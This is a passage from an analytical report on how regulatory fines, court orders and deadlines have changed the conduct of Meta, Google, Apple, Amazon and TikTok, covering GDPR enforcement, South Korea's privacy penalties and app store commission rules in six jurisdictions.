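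Wood's follow-up, covering 2024 to 2026, recorded 108 changes across 70 platforms, and only five platforms answered his questions, according to the 5Rights Foundation's *Impact of regulation of children's digital lives*. Many smaller services were still adding protections by default, often by checking ages. But at Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap, the largest category of changes was now tools that somebody has to turn on, such as parental controls, according to LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026). The Washington Post had earlier reported that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision enabled.

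Posos Devrani (2026), in *Regulation is working. That might be the problem*, offers two explanations. The four companies may already have built most of the defaults they needed, or they may have moved their effort to changes that are easy to announce and hard to verify. The evidence doesn't show which explanation is right. 5Rights blames weak enforcement for poor practice among the largest firms.

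The best example of large platforms giving up income is their restriction of advertising to teenagers. In 2021, as the Code's deadline approached, Meta stopped advertisers from targeting under-18s by their interests but still let them target by age, gender and location. By 2023 all four companies had stopped showing children adverts based on profiling. Wood links the first restrictions to the Code and the later end to profiled adverts to the EU's Digital Services Act, which bans them for children.

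## Whether larger data protection fines changed more

Deterrence theorists can accept that letters and deadlines get firms to make cheap changes, but they argue that expensive changes require large fines. European data protection law is a good test of this because its maximum fines rose steeply in 2018.

The maximum fine in France was 150,000 euros until 2016, when lawmakers raised it to 3 million. In Britain it was 500,000 pounds until the GDPR replaced it. The old British limit still applied when the ICO fined Facebook over Cambridge Analytica in October 2018, because the conduct predated the GDPR. The ICO imposed the maximum, which was about eight minutes of Facebook's 2017 revenue. Reding had calculated that the French fine on Google was 0.0003% of its turnover, so the GDPR's ceiling of 4% of turnover is roughly 13,000 times as high.

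Comparing Google's or Facebook's behaviour before and after 2018 can't isolate the effect of larger fines, because the GDPR also tightened the rules on consent and gave every national authority the same power to issue orders. Individual cases are more informative because their dates show whether a firm changed after a fine, an order or a court ruling, or before any of them.

### Fines imposed and fines paid

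European regulators had imposed about 7.1 billion euros in GDPR fines by 10 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026). Nine of the ten largest were against big technology companies. Ireland accounted for 4.04 billion and France for 1.1 billion, though the French figure includes fines under separate cookie rules. Luxembourg came third with 747 million, nearly all from one fine on Amazon that a court has annulled. Ireland has since fined Google 403 million. In November it also fined the company that runs the dating app Tinder 11 million, after an inquiry that the Data Protection Commission (2026) had opened in January 2020.

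Ireland has collected about €20 million in data protection fines. The Data Protection Commission publishes the status of each fine. In its list, last updated in April 2026, the totals are lopsided when technology companies are counted separately.

| Who was fined | Entries | Imposed | Collected | Share collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, WhatsApp, TikTok, LinkedIn and Twitter | 13 | 4,035 million euros | 17.45 million | 0.4% |
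| Councils, universities, banks, health bodies and others | 22 | 3.3 million | 2.6 million | 80% |

The smaller organisations have paid 19 of their 22 fines, including one as small as the 1,500 euros MOVE Ireland owed. Of the technology companies' fines, two have been paid. Meta paid 17 million euros over its security records, and Twitter paid 450,000 euros for reporting a data breach late and documenting it poorly.

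The size of a fine doesn't fully explain whether a firm contests it. WhatsApp is contesting a 5.5 million euro fine that followed a change to its terms requiring users to accept data processing, according to The Irish Times' *How Ireland's regulators are taking action against Big Tech* (2026). Paying would mean accepting a ruling about how it runs its service. But Meta is also contesting an 11 million euro fine over a data breach, so firms may appeal most fines.

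Irish law gives firms a reason to appeal, because an appeal blocks collection of a fine until it ends. Even if a firm accepts the decision, the fine is not payable until a court confirms it. By February 2026 the companies had gone to court over 13 of the 15 decisions against large platforms. Some of these cases were also waiting for a WhatsApp case at the EU's Court of Justice. The regulator said many of the fines depended on that case, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026).

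These cases take years. LinkedIn was fined 310 million euros in October 2024, following a complaint made in 2018. Two years after the fine, the Irish Supreme Court was preparing to hear an appeal on preliminary issues in LinkedIn's challenge, according to The Irish Times' *Supreme Court to hear appeal on preliminary issues arising in LinkedIn challenge* (2026).

Google's location data case shows how much delay can reduce the value of a fine. The 403 million euro fine, imposed in September 2026, was for conduct between May 2018 and February 2020. Google challenged it in court in November, according to The Irish Times' *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data* (2026). If Google loses and pays in 2030, the fine would be equivalent to about 128 million euros in 2018, when the conduct began, at the 10% discount rate used in the earlier worked example.

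Courts and regulators also cut fines. The ICO reduced a planned 183 million pound fine on British Airways to 20 million, partly because of the pandemic and partly because the airline had improved its security. A German court took 90% off a fine of 9.55 million euros on the telecoms firm 1&1. Delayed payment weakens fines too. A firm that can hold on to 400 million euros for several years, with some chance of keeping it, is deterred much less than the headline figure suggests. Valerie Lyons, a privacy consultant quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Deterring Data Privacy Violations in Big Tech*, thinks a fine doesn't deter at all until the firm has paid it. That goes too far, since a listed company generally has to set money aside once it expects to lose, and it has to pay lawyers in the meantime.

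### When courts separate the fine from the order

Most large GDPR decisions combine a fine with an order, so it is hard to tell which one the firm is reacting to. In two recent cases, the courts upheld one and rejected the other.

Luxembourg's regulator fined Amazon 746 million euros in July 2021 over its targeted advertising and ordered it to comply with the GDPR. A lower court rejected Amazon's appeal in March 2025, but the country's Administrative Court annulled the fine on 12 March 2026. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled in the meantime that regulators may fine only intentional or negligent breaches, and the Luxembourg regulator had not examined whether Amazon was at fault. The judges still agreed that Amazon had no valid legal ground for processing people's data and had not informed them properly. The case has gone back to the regulator, which may impose a new fine.

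By the time of the hearing, Amazon had already complied with the order, so the court treated that part of the dispute as irrelevant. Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD (2026), presents this as proof that its "main regulatory action" worked. It had just lost a record fine, so it had reason to emphasize the rest of its decision. Outsiders can do little to check its claim because national secrecy rules kept it from publishing the decision's details. Still, a court confirmed that Amazon had complied, and the company did so during its ultimately successful challenge to the fine. The fine may have helped, since Amazon couldn't have known in 2021 that a later ruling would spare it from paying.

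By contrast, a large fine has so far not stopped TikTok from sending European users' data to China. In 2025 the Irish regulator fined the company 530 million euros for the transfers, gave it six months to comply and ordered it to suspend them if it did not. In June 2026 Ireland's High Court upheld the fine but told the regulator to reconsider the suspension, so TikTok can keep sending the data. Stanciuc (2026), in *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban*, describes the suspension as the part that matters to TikTok commercially.

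The largest GDPR fine, 1.2 billion euros against Meta in May 2023, came with an order to suspend data transfers to the United States within five months. In July the European Commission approved a new data agreement with the American government, which gave Meta a lawful way to continue. Meta kept the transfers going and appealed against the fine.

### Meta's personalised advertising

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal ground to use personal data. These grounds include the user's consent, the company's need for the data to perform a contract, and a "legitimate interest" that the user's rights don't outweigh. Consent is the inconvenient one for an advertising company because people can refuse it.

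When the GDPR took effect, Facebook used its contract with users as the legal ground for personalised adverts, arguing that the adverts were part of the service it had promised them. The privacy group noyb complained immediately. Ireland's regulator accepted Facebook's argument in a draft decision, but other national authorities objected. The dispute went to the European Data Protection Board, where the authorities sit together. In December 2022 the board rejected Meta's legal ground and required Ireland to change its decision (EIP, 2023). The table shows what followed.

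| Date | Legal act | What Meta did next |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2022 | Ireland fines Meta 390 million euros and gives it three months to comply | April 2023: switches from contract to legitimate interest and offers an objection form |
| 4 July 2023 | The EU's Court of Justice rules that legitimate interest does not justify Facebook's personalised advertising without consent | |
| 14 July 2023 | Norway imposes a temporary ban and threatens a daily penalty | 1 August: announces that it intends to ask Europeans for consent |
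| 14 August 2023 | Norway's daily penalty begins | Sues to stop it, loses in September and keeps the old system |
| 27 October 2023 | The European board orders a ban across the European Economic Area, meaning the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein | 30 October: announces a choice between accepting tracking and paying from 9.99 euros a month |
| July 2024 | The European Commission finds provisionally that this choice breaks the Digital Markets Act | November 2024: cuts the price by about 40% and adds a free option with less personalised adverts |
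| 23 April 2025 | The Commission fines Meta 200 million euros and orders it to comply within 60 days | December 2025: agrees to offer a new choice between full and limited data use from January 2026 |

The 390 million euro fine produced a formal change. Meta swapped one legal ground for another and tracked people who did nothing as before. The order, reproduced in the Data Protection Commission's *Enforcement Notice* (2023), allowed Meta to change its legal ground, stating that a solution might include identifying "an appropriate alternative legal basis". However, the basis Meta chose was not appropriate either.

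Norway's penalty was small even by the standards of this history, at 1 million kroner (about 89,000 euros) a day, which Meta earned in under half a minute. According to TechCentral.ie, the total over the whole period would have been 81 million kroner, or about 7 million euros. When Norway announced the ban, Meta said that there would be no immediate impact on its services. Two weeks later, before it owed any money, it announced the move to consent. It then let the penalty run for months without changing anything.

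So the daily penalty is a poor explanation for the sequence of events. An appeals board held in June 2024 that Norway's regulator had no power to impose it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Datatilsynet investigation into Meta platforms Instagram and Facebook behavioural advertising practices*. The ban itself stood. Norway's main contribution was to use an urgent procedure in the GDPR to take the matter to the European board, which turned a temporary measure in a country of five and a half million people into a ban in thirty countries.

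The European ban was also better drafted than the Irish order. It explicitly prohibited relying on contract or legitimate interest as grounds for personalised advertising, which in practice left consent. It was due to take effect one week after Ireland served it, and anyone who disobeyed without a reasonable excuse risked criminal prosecution. Meta announced its new system three days after the board's decision and eleven days before Ireland served the notice. The Court of Justice's ruling in July had already made legitimate interest hard to defend. Meta can't have designed a subscription service in three days, and it had been preparing since at least August. The ban probably affected the timing of the launch more than the design of the system.

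Even then Meta gave up little advertising income, because most people will not pay a monthly fee to use Instagram without personalised advertising. The European Data Protection Board advised in April 2024 that large platforms would rarely obtain valid consent by offering only a choice between paying and being tracked. The Digital Markets Act, which imposes extra duties on the largest platforms, also requires them to offer an equivalent service to people who refuse tracking.

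The 200 million euro fine under that act was about 0.13% of Meta's 2024 revenue, against a maximum of 10%. Meta had introduced the free option with less personalised adverts five months earlier, so the investigation must account for that change. A week after the fine, Meta warned investors that modifying its advertising model to satisfy the Commission could significantly reduce its European revenue as early as the third quarter. The warning is the clearest sign that Meta feared an order to change how it sells adverts across the EU more than a fine it could easily absorb.

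Seven and a half years passed between noyb's complaint and the January 2026 terms. After each ruling, Meta moved to the closest position that the ruling left open. Its appeal against the 390 million euro fine was still pending in April 2026.

### France's cookie fines

France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, got a faster result from Google. Cookie rules come from a separate EU directive, so the CNIL can act against companies based in Ireland without waiting for the Irish regulator. An appeal in France also doesn't automatically suspend a penalty.

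On 31 December 2021 the CNIL fined Google 150 million euros and Facebook 60 million because visitors could accept cookies with one click but needed several to refuse. The CNIL gave both companies three months to make refusing as easy as accepting, with a penalty of 100,000 euros for each day they were late. In April 2022, as the three months ran out, Google introduced a "reject all" button on YouTube in France. It then extended the button to its other services and to the rest of the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland. Google said it had redesigned the banner partly at the CNIL's specific direction.

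The daily penalty equalled about 14 seconds of sales at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and the fine itself equalled less than six hours. Neither looks large enough to outweigh the income from tracking people who would have refused, though only Google knows how much that is. Google may have expected a much larger fine if it openly defied the CNIL. Several other European authorities were also tightening their guidance, so Google would probably have had to build the button before long. The three-month deadline is still the best explanation for the timing.

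The best evidence that larger fines change more is the comparison with 2014. That year the CNIL fined Google 150,000 euros over its privacy policy, and Google held out. The 2021 fine was a thousand times larger, and Google changed its product in a little over three months. But the 2014 fine came without a daily penalty, and complying would have been harder. Google would have had to limit how it combined data across its services, whereas in 2021 it could comply by adding a working button.

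Larger fines didn't make Google careful about cookies in general. The CNIL had fined it 100 million euros in December 2020 for placing advertising cookies without consent. In September 2025 it imposed a third fine, of 325 million euros, with another injunction, for showing adverts between emails without consent and for its handling of cookies, according to the EDPB's *Cookies and advertisements inserted between emails*. Google had fixed the banner that the CNIL had condemned. This time the invalid cookie consent was in the process for creating a Google account, according to Enforcement Tracker's *GOOGLE IRELAND LIMITED*. If Google had been responding to the total of its fines, it would have checked its other screens too.

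### South Korea's new maximum

South Korea's AI law limits fines to 30 million won, but its privacy law allows much larger ones. Since 11 September 2026 the privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, has been able to fine a company up to 10% of its total turnover, although the ordinary maximum is still 3%. For a company with sales of 10 trillion won, the largest possible fine has risen from 300 billion won to 1 trillion won, which is about 33,000 times the maximum under the AI law.

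A series of enormous data leaks prompted the change. In April 2025 SK Telecom, the country's largest mobile operator, disclosed that hackers had stolen data on about 23 million subscribers. The regulator fined it about 135 billion won, a record. In November the online retailer Coupang admitted to a leak affecting almost 34 million accounts, equivalent to about two-thirds of the population. The fine on SK Telecom had not made Korean companies safe within three months, but that is hardly enough time for a company to rebuild its security.

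SK Telecom's fine was also less than half of what the old 3% ceiling allowed, so the ceiling had not limited the regulator. Raising a ceiling that officials don't reach increases the threat only if firms believe officials will now behave differently.

The conditions for the higher tier make that more credible. According to CyberEyeQ's *South Korea PIPA Takes Effect* (2026), it covers repeated serious violations within three years, single incidents that affect at least 10 million people, and blatant disregard of an earlier corrective order. The Korea Herald's *Penalties for obstructing personal data breach probes, stronger sanctions for collusion* (2026) describes it slightly differently, as a penalty for breaches that are repeated, intentional or grossly negligent. On either reading, the 10% is for firms that have been warned or have been very careless. The design resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's,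 because the heaviest penalty can follow when a firm ignores an order.

Lawmakers also tried to influence managers whom a corporate fine might not affect. The chief executive now bears ultimate responsibility for data protection, and larger companies need their board's approval to appoint or dismiss a privacy officer. A company that can document its spending on privacy may get a lower fine, unless the breach was intentional or grossly negligent. This last rule rewards prevention before a breach, which a fine alone does only if managers think far enough ahead.

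It's too early to judge the effect. The higher maximum has applied for twelve weeks, and any extra spending on security will first show up in companies' accounts for 2026. The early response is likely to be mostly paperwork. CyberEyeQ, a newsletter for compliance staff, advised its readers to get the board's written approval for their privacy programme, check the documents appointing the privacy officer and keep records of what they spend. These steps don't themselves make data more secure, although a company has to spend something to have spending to record.

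Higher fines also give a company more reason to hide a leak. A Korean legislator has proposed surcharges for firms that conceal, destroy or falsify evidence during an investigation, and rewards for people who report those firms. If companies respond to the 10% ceiling by hiding more leaks, the regulator will detect fewer of them, and the expected penalty could rise by much less than the maximum did.

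### Size, certainty or the order

If the size of a fine determined how much a firm changed, the biggest changes in the European cases should have followed the largest fines.

| Case | Fine or maximum penalty | Status of the penalty | What the regulator ordered | What the firm did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, transfers to the US | 1.2 billion euros | On appeal | Suspend transfers | Continued under a new EU–US agreement |
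| Amazon, advertising | 746 million | Annulled | Comply with the GDPR | Complied before the 2026 hearing |
| TikTok, transfers to China | 530 million | Upheld in June 2026 | Suspend transfers unless they comply | Continues while the regulator reconsiders |
| Meta, advertising (Ireland) | 390 million | On appeal in April 2026 | Find a valid legal ground | Chose another invalid one |
| Google, cookie banner | 150 million | Not suspended by an appeal | Make refusing as easy as accepting | Added "reject all" across Europe |
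| Meta, advertising (Norway) | About 7 million | Struck down | Stop advertising based on contract or legitimate interest | Announced a move to consent, then delayed |

There is no sign that larger fines led to larger changes, but six well-known cases are weak evidence, and comparing them by the size of the fine is biased. Regulators tend to impose their largest fines for the practices that matter most to a company, which are the ones it will defend hardest. Meta could not run Facebook in Europe in its present form without sending data to the United States, whereas Google could keep running its search engine after adding one button. A fine of 1.2 billion euros might have quickly ended a less valuable practice.

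The certainty of having to pay explains firms' behaviour somewhat better than the size of the fine. Google acted fastest, and the regulator it faced can collect penalties during an appeal. Meta and TikTok have spent years contesting Irish fines that nobody could collect in the meantime. But Meta announced its move to consent while it was fighting a Norwegian penalty in court, which it never had to pay, and Amazon complied while the courts were still deciding whether it owed anything. Neither change would be expected if certainty of payment were the main influence.

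The order attached to each fine best explains the changes, mainly because it accounts for both what each firm changed and when. Google added the button that the CNIL had demanded. Meta replaced the legal ground that Ireland had rejected, and turned to consent once the Court of Justice and the European board had ruled out the others. Where an order lapsed or went back to the regulator, the practice continued. The orders also explain the disappointing results, because firms did what the orders specified and seldom more. A vague order such as Ireland's lets the firm choose the cheapest interpretation.

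Deterrence theorists make a good argument that an order is only as strong as the penalty for ignoring it. Disobeying a GDPR order can itself cost a firm 4% of turnover, so the large maximum may influence firms even when no fine is imposed. The cases can't rule this out, since every large company in the table faced the same maximum. It would also explain why firms respond to requests that carry no fine. In 2024 Meta told the Irish regulator that it planned to train its AI models on Europeans' public posts, and the regulator asked it to pause. Meta paused and made improvements before going ahead, according to Linkomies (2025), in *Are data protection fines effective?*. If Meta had refused, the regulator could have issued an order, and possibly a fine running to billions. Under the old British or French maximum, the threat behind the request would have been much weaker.

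Google's changes to its location data settings are harder to attribute to a fine. Duball reports in *Ireland's DPC fines Google 403M euros to close 2020 location data inquiry* that Google told Reuters the 403 million euro penalty concerned "historical policies" that it had revised at various points since 2019. If so, some of the changes came before the Irish inquiry opened, and the early ones came years before anybody knew the size of the fine. Google may have been reacting to the consumer group complaints that started the inquiry. The regulator evidently thought the changes were insufficient, since it still gave Google six months to comply.

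Fines may matter more for companies that regulators haven't named, because an order binds only the company it is addressed to. The French websites that added reject buttons after the CNIL fined Google and Meta had received no such order, and most could not have afforded years in court.

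## What competition fines and app store rules changed

Google could add a "reject all" button and keep running the same business. App store commissions are a harder test of regulation because they cost little to collect, so most of any reduction a regulator forces comes out of profit. Sellers of subscriptions or game items inside iPhone apps have traditionally had to use Apple's payment system, and Apple has kept 30% of the price, or 15% from smaller developers. Google has charged similar rates in its Play Store.

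Since 2021, authorities in the Netherlands, South Korea, the EU, Japan, the United States and Britain have all challenged Apple's and Google's app store rules. Most wanted developers to be free to use other payment systems and to tell users about cheaper prices outside the app, known as "steering". The penalties behind these demands ranged from none to a tenth of worldwide turnover, so the six cases allow a rough comparison of how penalty size affects behaviour. The comparison is imperfect because a concession in one country could weaken the companies' position in the next.

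### Small penalties: the Netherlands and South Korea

The Dutch order of August 2021 covered only dating apps. On 15 January 2022 Apple told the regulator, ACM, how it would comply. ACM decided that the changes fell short on several points and charged Apple the first weekly penalty of 5 million euros.

Over the next two months Apple agreed to let dating apps use another payment system but kept most of its commission. It charged 27% on those sales and wanted a monthly record of them so that it could collect, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Fines in Dutch Antitrust Case Hit 50 Million Euros* (2022). Developers also had to choose between Apple's system and another one, while ACM wanted them to be able to offer both. The penalties grew each week as ACM rejected Apple's terms. Apple improved its proposal on Sunday 27 March, the day before ACM announced that the total had reached the €50 million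 cap. ACM welcomed the proposal but thought it too late to cancel the last payment, as Competition Policy International's *Dutch Watchdog Fines Apple For 10th Time* reported. Apple also had reason to act that weekend because Reuters had reported that a further round of penalties could be higher. ACM accepted the final terms in June.

Those terms saved developers almost nothing. On a 10 euro subscription, Apple's commission fell from 3 euros to 2.70, but the developer also had to pay a card processor. If the processor charged 3%, the developer still paid 3 euros in total.

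Apple earned about 95 billion dollars in its 2021 financial year, so the weekly penalty equalled roughly half an hour of profit.

But the penalty was huge next to what Apple earned from Dutch dating apps. A 30% commission would match the fine of 5 million euros a week only if users spent 16.7 million euros a week, or about 50 euros a year for every resident of the Netherlands, and they spend far less than that on dating apps. By Becker's arithmetic, Apple should have complied in the first week. The most likely reason it didn't is that it was protecting the App Store's rules in other countries, where regulators could have used a Dutch concession as a model. A penalty can far exceed the gain from one breach and still be too small to make a firm comply if the firm is defending a practice it follows worldwide.

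Apple kept its commission after the penalties. At Apple's request, a Dutch court had suspended the part of the order that covered it. On 16 June 2025 the District Court of Rotterdam upheld almost all of ACM's decision and lifted the suspension. The court also confirmed that Apple owed the original 50 million euros, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *A swipe at Apple's power*. ACM gave Apple six weeks to change the commission or face another 5 million euros a week, again up to 50 million. Apple appealed to the country's highest administrative court for business cases, and ACM has since postponed enforcement until six weeks after that court rules. More than five years after the order, Apple has not had to pay any penalty for keeping its commission.

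Unlike the Netherlands, which relied only on a case, South Korea had a law against app stores forcing developers to use their payment systems. In 2021 it became the first country to enforce such a ban, according to ABC News' *South Korea fines Google and Apple over unfair app market practices* (2026). Google and Apple then let apps use other systems but charged 26% on the sales, only four percentage points below their standard rate. They still barred payments through outside websites.

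In October 2023 the communications regulator proposed fining Google and Apple up to 68 billion won. Critics dismissed the fines as a slap on the wrist, according to KED Global, a Korean business news service. The regulator then took no further action, which The Asia Business Daily's *Google and Apple Continue Unfair Practices in Korea* blamed on its paralysis after an impeachment and a shortage of members had left it without a chair. Its successor heard both companies in 2026 and postponed the decision again, according to The Investor, another Korean business site.

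On 28 October 2026, Korea's regulator fined Google 42.9 billion won and Apple 20.81 billion won over their in-app payment practices (Nam, 2026, *Korea fines Google, Apple combined $47.6 mil. over in-app payment practices*). This was the first enforcement of the 2021 law. Nam notes that the 2023 notice had no legal force. The regulator also ordered both firms to allow links to outside payment pages and revise their commissions within three months of receiving the orders.

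Apple's fine of about 15.5 million dollars equals a little over an hour of its profit at the 2025 rate. Apple recovers it by charging 26% on 80 billion won of sales, an amount Korean iPhone users probably spend within weeks. The fine works almost purely as a price, and it took five years to arrive. *Google and Apple fined in South Korea over in-app payment rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the regulator's chair hopes the penalty will be "a turning point" for the app market and that Apple disagrees with the decision.

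Google announced in March 2026, seven months before the fine, that it would allow outside payments and lower its fees from 31 December. The fine can't have caused those changes, though the open case may have. The orders will be a better test because they require the firms to change the commission itself. But a court could still intervene. In September 2026 the Seoul High Court struck down a separate 42.1 billion won fine on Google for pressing game developers to launch on its store first, but upheld the finding that Google had broken competition law. Lee (2026) explains in *Google wins partial victory as South Korean court annuls Play Store fine* that the judges thought the regulator had counted too much revenue when calculating the fine.

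### Large maximum fines: the EU and Japan

The European Commission can fine a firm up to 10% of turnover under the Digital Markets Act. But it relies mainly on "constant regulatory dialogue" with "gatekeepers", the act's term for the largest platform companies, according to its *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026). By April 2026 the Commission had opened seven investigations into non-compliance. Two had ended in fines, on Apple and Meta, and a third had ended without a finding because Apple changed its product during the talks.

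Apple had until March 2024 to comply. That January it announced that Europeans could install apps from rival stores and pay through other systems. It also introduced a charge, the Core Technology Fee, of 50 euro cents for each user's first installation of an app in a year, beyond the first million. Unless exempt, a developer with two million such installations owed half a million euros a year even if its users spent nothing. A rival store would have struggled to attract popular free apps on those terms.

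In the month the duties took effect, the Commission fined Apple about 1.8 billion euros under ordinary competition law for stopping music services such as Spotify from telling iPhone users about cheaper subscriptions. A year later, in April 2025, it found that Apple's rules for apps in general still restricted developers from directing users to cheaper offers elsewhere. It fined Apple 500 million euros under the new act and ordered it to remove the restrictions within 60 days. In its published decision, the Commission threatened periodic penalties if Apple missed the deadline, according to the Apple news site 9to5Mac.

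The European Commission's 500 million euro fine on Apple for not complying with the Digital Markets Act (DMA) was about two days of the company's profit. iDrop News' *Apple Hit With 500 Million Euro Fine For DMA Non-Compliance* estimates the maximum fine at 39 billion dollars, so the Commission imposed around 1.5% of what it could have.

Apple responded by loosening its rules on links and restructuring its fees. Developers could now send users elsewhere to buy, but they faced an "initial acquisition fee", a "store services fee" and a commission for Apple's technology. The Coalition for App Fairness' *DMA Health Check* (2026) put the combined charge at up to 20% and complained about a warning screen that Apple showed to users who followed a link. The coalition, which called the fine "the cost of doing business", represents developers, including Epic Games and others that have fought Apple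 for years. However, the fees it describes are easy to check against Apple's terms, and Apple later abolished two of them.

In August 2026, after more talks with the Commission, Apple (2026) announced a single set of terms that took effect on 1 October. The standard commission through its own payment system fell to 26%. Developers who use another payment system inside the app pay 20%, and those who link out to a website pay 15%. Developers of apps distributed outside the App Store pay 5% of their digital sales instead of the fee per installation. At that rate, a developer with two million installations owes half a million euros only if its users spend 10 million euros a year.

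Apple didn't have to lower the rate for developers who never leave its own system in order to allow links, and doing so is costly. The new terms also seem to settle the Dutch dispute indirectly, since they cover every developer distributing apps in the EU, presumably including those who make dating apps.

Reactions to Apple's new terms were split. Lovejoy (2026), in *Apple's long-running app store battle with the EU*, thought the dispute appeared to be over. The head of Aptoide, a rival app store, called the announcement one of the most significant since the law took effect (Xinhua, *Apple makes further concessions as EU's Digital Markets Act gains traction*, 2026). Publishers, who sell news subscriptions through apps, called the remaining fees excessive (Moschakis, *Publishers warn Apple's new App Store terms preserve excessive fees*, 2026). Eighteen organisations, which read the act as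 making steering free of charge, wrote to the Commission that 15% "is not zero" (Mobilegamer.biz, *Apple's new EU App Store terms still breach the DMA*, 2026). What the Commission wrote in 2025 suggested that it largely agreed with them, but in 2026 it welcomed the terms and promised to monitor them.

Japan got almost the same changes as Europe without a fine. Its Mobile Software Competition Act took full effect on 18 December 2025 and allows fines of up to 20% of relevant turnover in Japan. The day before, Apple (2025) announced that it would allow rival app stores and outside payments there. It cut its basic commission from 30% to 21%, plus 5% for developers who keep using its payment system, according to MLex's *Apple revises iOS rules in Japan to comply with new competition law* (2025). The total of 26% is the rate that European developers got ten months later. The charge on sales through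 web links was 15%, the same as in Europe. Japanese users can also set the iPhone's side button to start a voice assistant other than Siri, according to MacRumors' *Japan App Store Gets Alternative Marketplaces, Third-Party Payments and More* (2025).

Google had less to open up, because Android phones could already install apps from other stores. It let developers in Japan offer other payment methods and link to outside offers, and it gave users a choice of browser and search engine. *Starting Up the Competition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the law as already reshaping the market, but it was published early, and new terms do not necessarily change what people use.

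Supporters of guidance-first regulation could claim Japan as their best case. Lawmakers passed the act in 2024, backed it with a heavy penalty, and left about eighteen months for officials and firms to work out the details. Both firms made changes by the deadline. A deterrence theorist would reply that Japan benefited from software for rival stores that Apple had already built in Europe under threat of fines. Both are probably right. Copying a European feature into Japan takes Apple little work, but lowering the commission by nine percentage points costs it revenue, and Europe had not obtained that cut as of December 2025.

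### Contempt of court in the United States

The largest concession came in the United States, where regulators imposed no fine. Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite*, sued Apple in 2020 and lost most of its case. But in 2021 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, issued an injunction requiring Apple to let developers add buttons or links to other ways of paying. The injunction became final in January 2024, when the Supreme Court declined to hear Apple's appeal.

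Apple then allowed links but charged a commission of 12% to 27% on the resulting purchases, according to IPWatchdog's *High Court Grants Cert in Apple's Challenge to Ninth Circuit Contempt Ruling* (2026). The commission applied to anything a user bought within seven days of following a link. Apple also restricted where links could appear, how they looked and what they said. A developer paying 27% plus card processing fees had no reason to add a link.

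Access to Apple's files set this case apart. Internal documents showed that Apple had modelled how much friction would make developers give up on links altogether, according to a case summary by the Federalist Society, an American lawyers' association. In April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in contempt for disobeying a court order. She found that Apple had designed the fee to make outside purchases "economically non-viable", according to the law firm Perkins Coie. She banned any commission on those purchases and referred the matter to federal prosecutors.

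American developers could then send users to their own websites without paying Apple. The judge had set the fee at zero, which no other authority had done.

The judge's ban on the fee may not last. In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the contempt finding but told her to reconsider the ban because Apple is "entitled to some compensation" for the use of its technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Apple Loses Appeals Court Ruling in App Store Fight With Epic* (2025). In June 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear Apple's appeal, and in August it briefly halted the lower court's work on the fee, according to Law360's *Apple Gets Brief Pause In App Store Case From High Court*.

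The Supreme Court's question bears on how far firms can comply in name only. The 2021 injunction never mentioned commissions, and Apple (2026) argues that a court can't punish a company for contempt without "clear notice of the specific conduct prohibited". AppleInsider's *Amicus briefs show strong support of Apple's arguments* (2026) reports that the federal government's lawyer has backed Apple on that point. Epic answers that such a standard would lead to "a never-ending game of whack-a-mole" (Law360, *'No Fair Ground Of Doubt'*). Spotify and Microsoft are among the companies that support Epic (Levytam, *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal*, 2026).

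Apple's legal argument is reasonable, since a firm should be able to tell from an order what it may do. But if Apple wins, every American order against a large company will restrict only what its exact words cover, and the firms that can pay for the most careful lawyers will gain most.

### Commitments in Britain

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has powers like the Commission's, including fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. In October 2025 it gave Apple and Google "strategic market status", the British equivalent of gatekeeper status. It could then have imposed binding rules on them, but it instead accepted commitments from them, which it published in final form in April 2026.

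The two companies promised fairer and clearer app review, fair ranking in their stores, and protection for the data they collect from developers during review. Apple also promised a process for developers to request access to the iPhone's features. The CMA calls the approach "pragmatic and flexible" and stresses its immediate benefits. The law firm Steptoe notes in *The United Kingdom Competition and Markets Authority Demurs From Imposing Conduct Requirements* that this was the first decision of any kind under the new regime, so its softness is also a signal to other firms.

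The CMA can't directly enforce these commitments, according to *Apple and Google commit to app store reforms* by Ashfords, another law firm. If a company breaks them, the CMA would have to impose a binding requirement. The commitments also don't cover payments. The CMA asked for evidence about steering on the day it published them, according to the CMA's *Google's mobile platform*. So Britain quickly obtained promises about procedure, where Apple and Google had little income to lose, and postponed the question of payments, which every other authority found hard.

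### The six cases side by side

| Place | Penalty | Procedure | Resulting change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 5 million euros a week, 50 million in all | Order in 2021, upheld in 2025, now on appeal | Other payment systems in dating apps from 2022, at 27% |
| South Korea | 63.7 billion won (about $48 million) | Law in 2021, proposal in 2023, fines and orders in 2026 | Other payment systems at 26%; links and new commissions now due |
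| EU | 500 million euros; maximum 10% of turnover | Dialogue, then a fine and an order, then more dialogue | From October 2026: 26% through Apple, 20% through other systems, 15% through links, 5% outside the App Store |
| Japan | None by the deadline; maximum 20% of relevant turnover | Law with a fixed start date and a long preparation | From December 2025: 26% through Apple, 21% through other systems, 15% through links |
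| United States | No fine; contempt of court | Injunction in 2021, contempt order in 2025 | Links with no commission from 2025, until courts settle a fee |
| Britain | None; maximum 10% of turnover | Commitments | Promises on review, ranking and data; payments still under study |

The rates are Apple's standard ones, and smaller developers pay less.

Apple's charge on outside payments fell as new terms appeared, from 27% and 26% in 2022 to 21% in Japan and 20% in the EU. This is consistent with pressure building up across countries, and it weakens the case for crediting any single penalty. The size of the penalty explains little, since Apple paid 500 million euros in the EU and nothing in Japan but ended up with nearly the same prices in both. In the United States, Apple lost money on links because a judge set the rate it could charge.

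A table like this also makes some regimes look more effective than they are, because it counts what a firm permits even if hardly anyone uses the new options. The Commission's review reports that technical obstacles and gatekeepers' design choices discourage people from using alternatives, and that many small businesses don't know they have new rights.

### Google's European fines

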